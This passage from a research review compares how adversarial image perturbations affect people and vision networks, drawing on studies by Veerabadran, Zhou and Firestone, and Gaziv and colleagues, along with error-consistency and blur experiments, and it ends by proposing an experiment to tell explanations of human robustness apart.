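Extra time didn't completely remove the effect either. When Veerabadran's group repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. The group points out that perturbations this large may simply hide useful details.

### Small nudges with unlimited time

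The group's main experiments used perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255, which covers the sizes common in machine learning. Participants viewed two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they wanted. In the strictest test, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and participants had to pick the more cat-like one. In other blocks they picked the version more like the other class, so a general preference for the cleaner image could not explain the results.

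About 390 people took part in each experiment. Their choices shifted toward the attacker's version by roughly three to seven percentage points on average, and the shift grew with the size of the perturbation. At a perturbation size of 2/255, people picked the attacker's version in 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations picked it in 85.3%. A person who followed the perturbation in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 52%. The network would have to follow it in about 71% of trials and guess in the rest to reach its score.

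People therefore pick up some of the signal that fools networks, but it rarely determines what they see. They made few errors when asked directly to classify single images, even with perturbations of 16/255.

The choices also hint that changes to edges matter. Participants preferred perturbations made with transformers to ones made with convolutional networks, and the transformers' perturbations contained more edges. Across pairs of images, preference correlated weakly with edge strength (0.16). Edges come before parts in Biederman's theory, so an attack on edges could influence people whether or not they then use parts.

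### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a network had given to a strange image. In their first experiment, people saw 48 patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently classifies as objects. When choosing between the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When choosing from all 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance.

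That last figure is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people agreed with the network on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance. A participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as beating chance. About 45% of blindfolded participants would have beaten chance by the same scoring.

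They then ran the test with harder alternatives. For example, the network classified a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" beside "volcano". Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. For static-like images that they generated themselves, agreement was at chance. People seem to have been guessing sensibly from colour and outline.

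Most of these images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they had no original class to disguise. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image. They suggested that the eye may be unable to detect such faint noise, in which case people's resistance to it is little evidence of how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an attacker changes an object's colour or pose, which people can plainly see. That is a good argument about vision in general, but it doesn't address whether people resist faint noise because they can't see it.

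### Perturbations made with robust networks

The largest effects on people come from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They made perturbations with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 instead of an ordinary one, then showed the perturbed images for 200 milliseconds to people, who chose among nine animal classes.

When perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. When a perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same L2 norm from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, nor did partly blending in a real picture of the target class.

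A limit of 30 allows large changes, averaging about 20 brightness steps per value on these images. It is about two and a half times the greatest length possible at 8/255. But it is well below 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of length 30 does not stop people recognising the object. The targeted effect also began well below the limit, and the chance of an answer naming the target had passed 10% by a length of 9.

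These images may not count as adversarial examples, because if most people see a dog as a frog after the change, the picture has arguably become a picture of a frog. But the change was much smaller than anyone had thought necessary, so small changes in some directions can greatly alter what people see too, and adversarially trained networks can find some of those directions. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy by as much as a second robust network's. The comparison is fair because the attacker had white-box access to neither.

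This result is the hardest to reconcile with the structured proposals. A ResNet-50 has no explicit parts, no feedback and no model of the scene, yet adversarial training alone brought its weaknesses much closer to a person's. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that people become robust through adversarial training, which would be implausible because children don't grow up with an attacker altering everything they see. But human-like sensitivity evidently doesn't require the proposed structures.

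Brain data support the same conclusion. Gaziv and colleagues cite recordings in which sites in the monkey visual cortex were about as sensitive to targeted perturbations as units in the deep layers of robust networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at natural scenes to test models of the areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. In that study, only the models built on robust networks had brain-like directions of sensitivity.

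### Feedback, sparse codes and several glances

If feedback or repeated glances protect people, adding them to a network should protect it too. Veerabadran and colleagues cite robustness gains in networks with connections between neurons in the same layer, and in others with connections running both ways between layers. Such gains may reflect a faulty attack, because PGD was probably not working properly against CNN-F, the feedback network of Huang and colleagues.

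Glances have fared worse. The ensemble that imitates small eye movements lost most of its claimed robustness once outsiders designed an attack for it.

Sparse coding is a third idea from biology. Neurons compete to describe the image, and only a few stay active. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the patterns that the neurons stand for, the activities $a$ minimise

$$\tfrac12\|x - \Phi a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

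The second term penalizes all activity. In the simplest case, where the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles, each neuron's activity is its raw response minus $\lambda$, or zero if the response is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a perturbation that adds 0.05 to a silent neuron has no effect, but it raises an active neuron from 0.50 to 0.55, the same increase as without the competition. Sparse coding can therefore stop an attacker from activating thousands of irrelevant neurons, but it doesn't protect the relevant ones. Filtering out small changes also hides useful gradients from a gradient attack, so any measured gain in robustness needs an adaptive test.

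Some designs copy the brain more directly. Gaziv and colleagues cite work by Dapello and others that improved robustness by placing a simulated primary visual cortex in front of a convolutional network, and later by training networks to match neural recordings from monkeys. The simulated cortex models an early stage of vision, long before the brain represents parts or scenes. Training on the recordings could transfer whatever makes monkeys robust without revealing what it is.

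### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Another approach compares errors on distorted images, such as noisy or colour-inverted ones. Two observers who are both usually right will often agree by accident, so researchers use error consistency, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, they should agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.375.

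The group behind *PartImageNet++ Dataset* made this comparison for its ResNet-50.

| Training | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 |
| Part labels | 0.204 |
| Adversarial training | 0.252 |
| Both | 0.261 |

The group takes this as evidence that people recognise objects by their parts. But part labels raised error consistency by 0.009, while adversarial training raised it by 0.057, over six times as much. The table gives no margins of error and error consistency is a noisy measure, so the 0.009 gain could be noise.

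Blurring the test images takes much less computation than either of these changes and does more to bring a model's behavior close to people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tried this on a large CLIP model without retraining it. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, while people score 0.43 with one another. On images whose shape and texture conflict, its share of shape-based answers rose from 60% to 96%, the same as for people.

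When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 0.35 for human-like errors. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, which shrinks every picture to the same size. Some researchers had credited Imagen's score to its generative training, so CLIP's result undercuts a popular argument for generative vision. The best blur also roughly matches the loss of fine detail in human vision when a picture appears for 200 milliseconds.

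Blur may also explain some of people's resistance to faint noise. The best blur, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, reduces independent pixel noise to about a ninth, so noise of 8 brightness steps falls to less than one. It wouldn't stop an attacker who knows about the blur and makes smoother perturbations. Elsayed's group tried to make such perturbations with its artificial retina. A blurred CLIP model would probably make human-like errors and still fail under a white-box attack, so similar errors are weak evidence of similar robustness.

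### The best mixture of two objectives

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed a different confusion. Generative and discriminative models usually differ in size, design and training data, so they used one design for both. A softmax classifier depends only on the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no class probability, which leaves the overall level free to carry other information. In a joint energy-based model, or JEM, it indicates how probable the image is:

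$$p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the score for class $y$. Adding 5 to every score makes the image about 148 times as probable.

The group trained 11 versions, each with a different weight $\alpha$ on modelling images and $1-\alpha$ on naming them. In each of six comparisons with people, the best $\alpha$ was between 0 and 1. It was 0.3 for matching which regions of an object people look at and 0.8 for matching which pictures people are unsure about. Most of the others were near 0.5 or 0.6. On judgements of how glossy a surface looks, the purely discriminative version did better than the purely generative one, the opposite of an earlier finding from models with different designs.

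The result is more favorable to the generative theory than the title, which suggests a compromise between two theories. At $\alpha = 1$ the model never learns which label goes with which picture, so it could hardly name objects well. Since $\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, an equal mixture is close to training a full generative classifier, apart from a rescaling that keeps either term from dominating.

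None of the six comparisons involved an adversarial attack, and an earlier JEM lost most of its accuracy when Chen and colleagues attacked it. Hybrid training can apparently make a model more humanlike in several ways and still leave it easy to fool.

### Other things that set people apart

Veerabadran and colleagues list several differences between human vision and deep networks besides feedback. People learn from far richer data, use vision for many tasks and perceive objects in depth. They cite studies in which networks became more robust with larger training sets, training on several tasks at once, or separate representations of objects and depth.

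Seeing a large number of images is unlikely to be enough to make vision robust. Large commercial models have been trained on vast numbers of pictures, and perturbations made on public networks still changed how they described images. These models mostly lack continuous experience. A child watches a cup turn, pass through shadow and disappear behind a hand, and learns that it is the same cup throughout. This could teach a visual system to ignore patterns that flicker from one moment to the next, including some that predict the label well in still photographs. The system could plausibly stop relying on Ilyas's fragile features this way, without being trained against an attacker, but none of these studies tested this.

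Eye movements can't be essential to the resistance measured so far. People resisted most of the attack in pictures shown for 63 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move to a second point.

Noise in neurons is harder to dismiss as an explanation for human robustness. Randomised smoothing uses noise to provide a provable guarantee, at least against small changes, and an attacker cannot know in advance how a person's neurons will fire. But Veerabadran's group found pictures that swayed separate groups of people in the same direction. Noise that differs from one viewing to the next wouldn't produce that agreement, although it could still weaken the pictures' effect.

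### An experiment to tell them apart

Perturbations made for ordinary networks affect people too little to compare the explanations, so the experiment should start with perturbations made for robust networks, like Gaziv's. Their magnitude should be set so that they change about half of people's answers, which leaves room for the effect to grow or shrink. The explanations then predict different results.

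| Explanation | Comparison | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The same brief exposure, with and without a mask | Attacks work much better with the mask |
| Eye movements | Long viewing, with the eyes free or the picture locked to the gaze | Attacks work better when the picture is locked |
| Noise in neurons | The same person sees the same picture many times, among others | Answers vary from one viewing to the next |
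| Parts or scene inference | Perturbations from networks with and without that structure, equally robust and equally accurate | The structured network's perturbations affect people more |
| Lifelong video | Networks trained on continuous video or on the same frames in random order | Only the first becomes robust |
| Sheer experience | Networks trained on increasing amounts of either | Both become robust as the amount grows |

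Gaziv and colleagues came close to the first comparison when they varied viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. They found little difference, which is some evidence against a role for slow feedback. But they used no mask, so the brain could keep processing even the briefest image after it disappeared. Repeating their test with Elsayed's masks would need no new network, and their whole study used only 119 people. The fourth comparison matters most for the structured proposals. It is also the hardest to run, because someone must first build a part-based or generative network that withstands attacks designed against it as well as an adversarially trained ResNet does.
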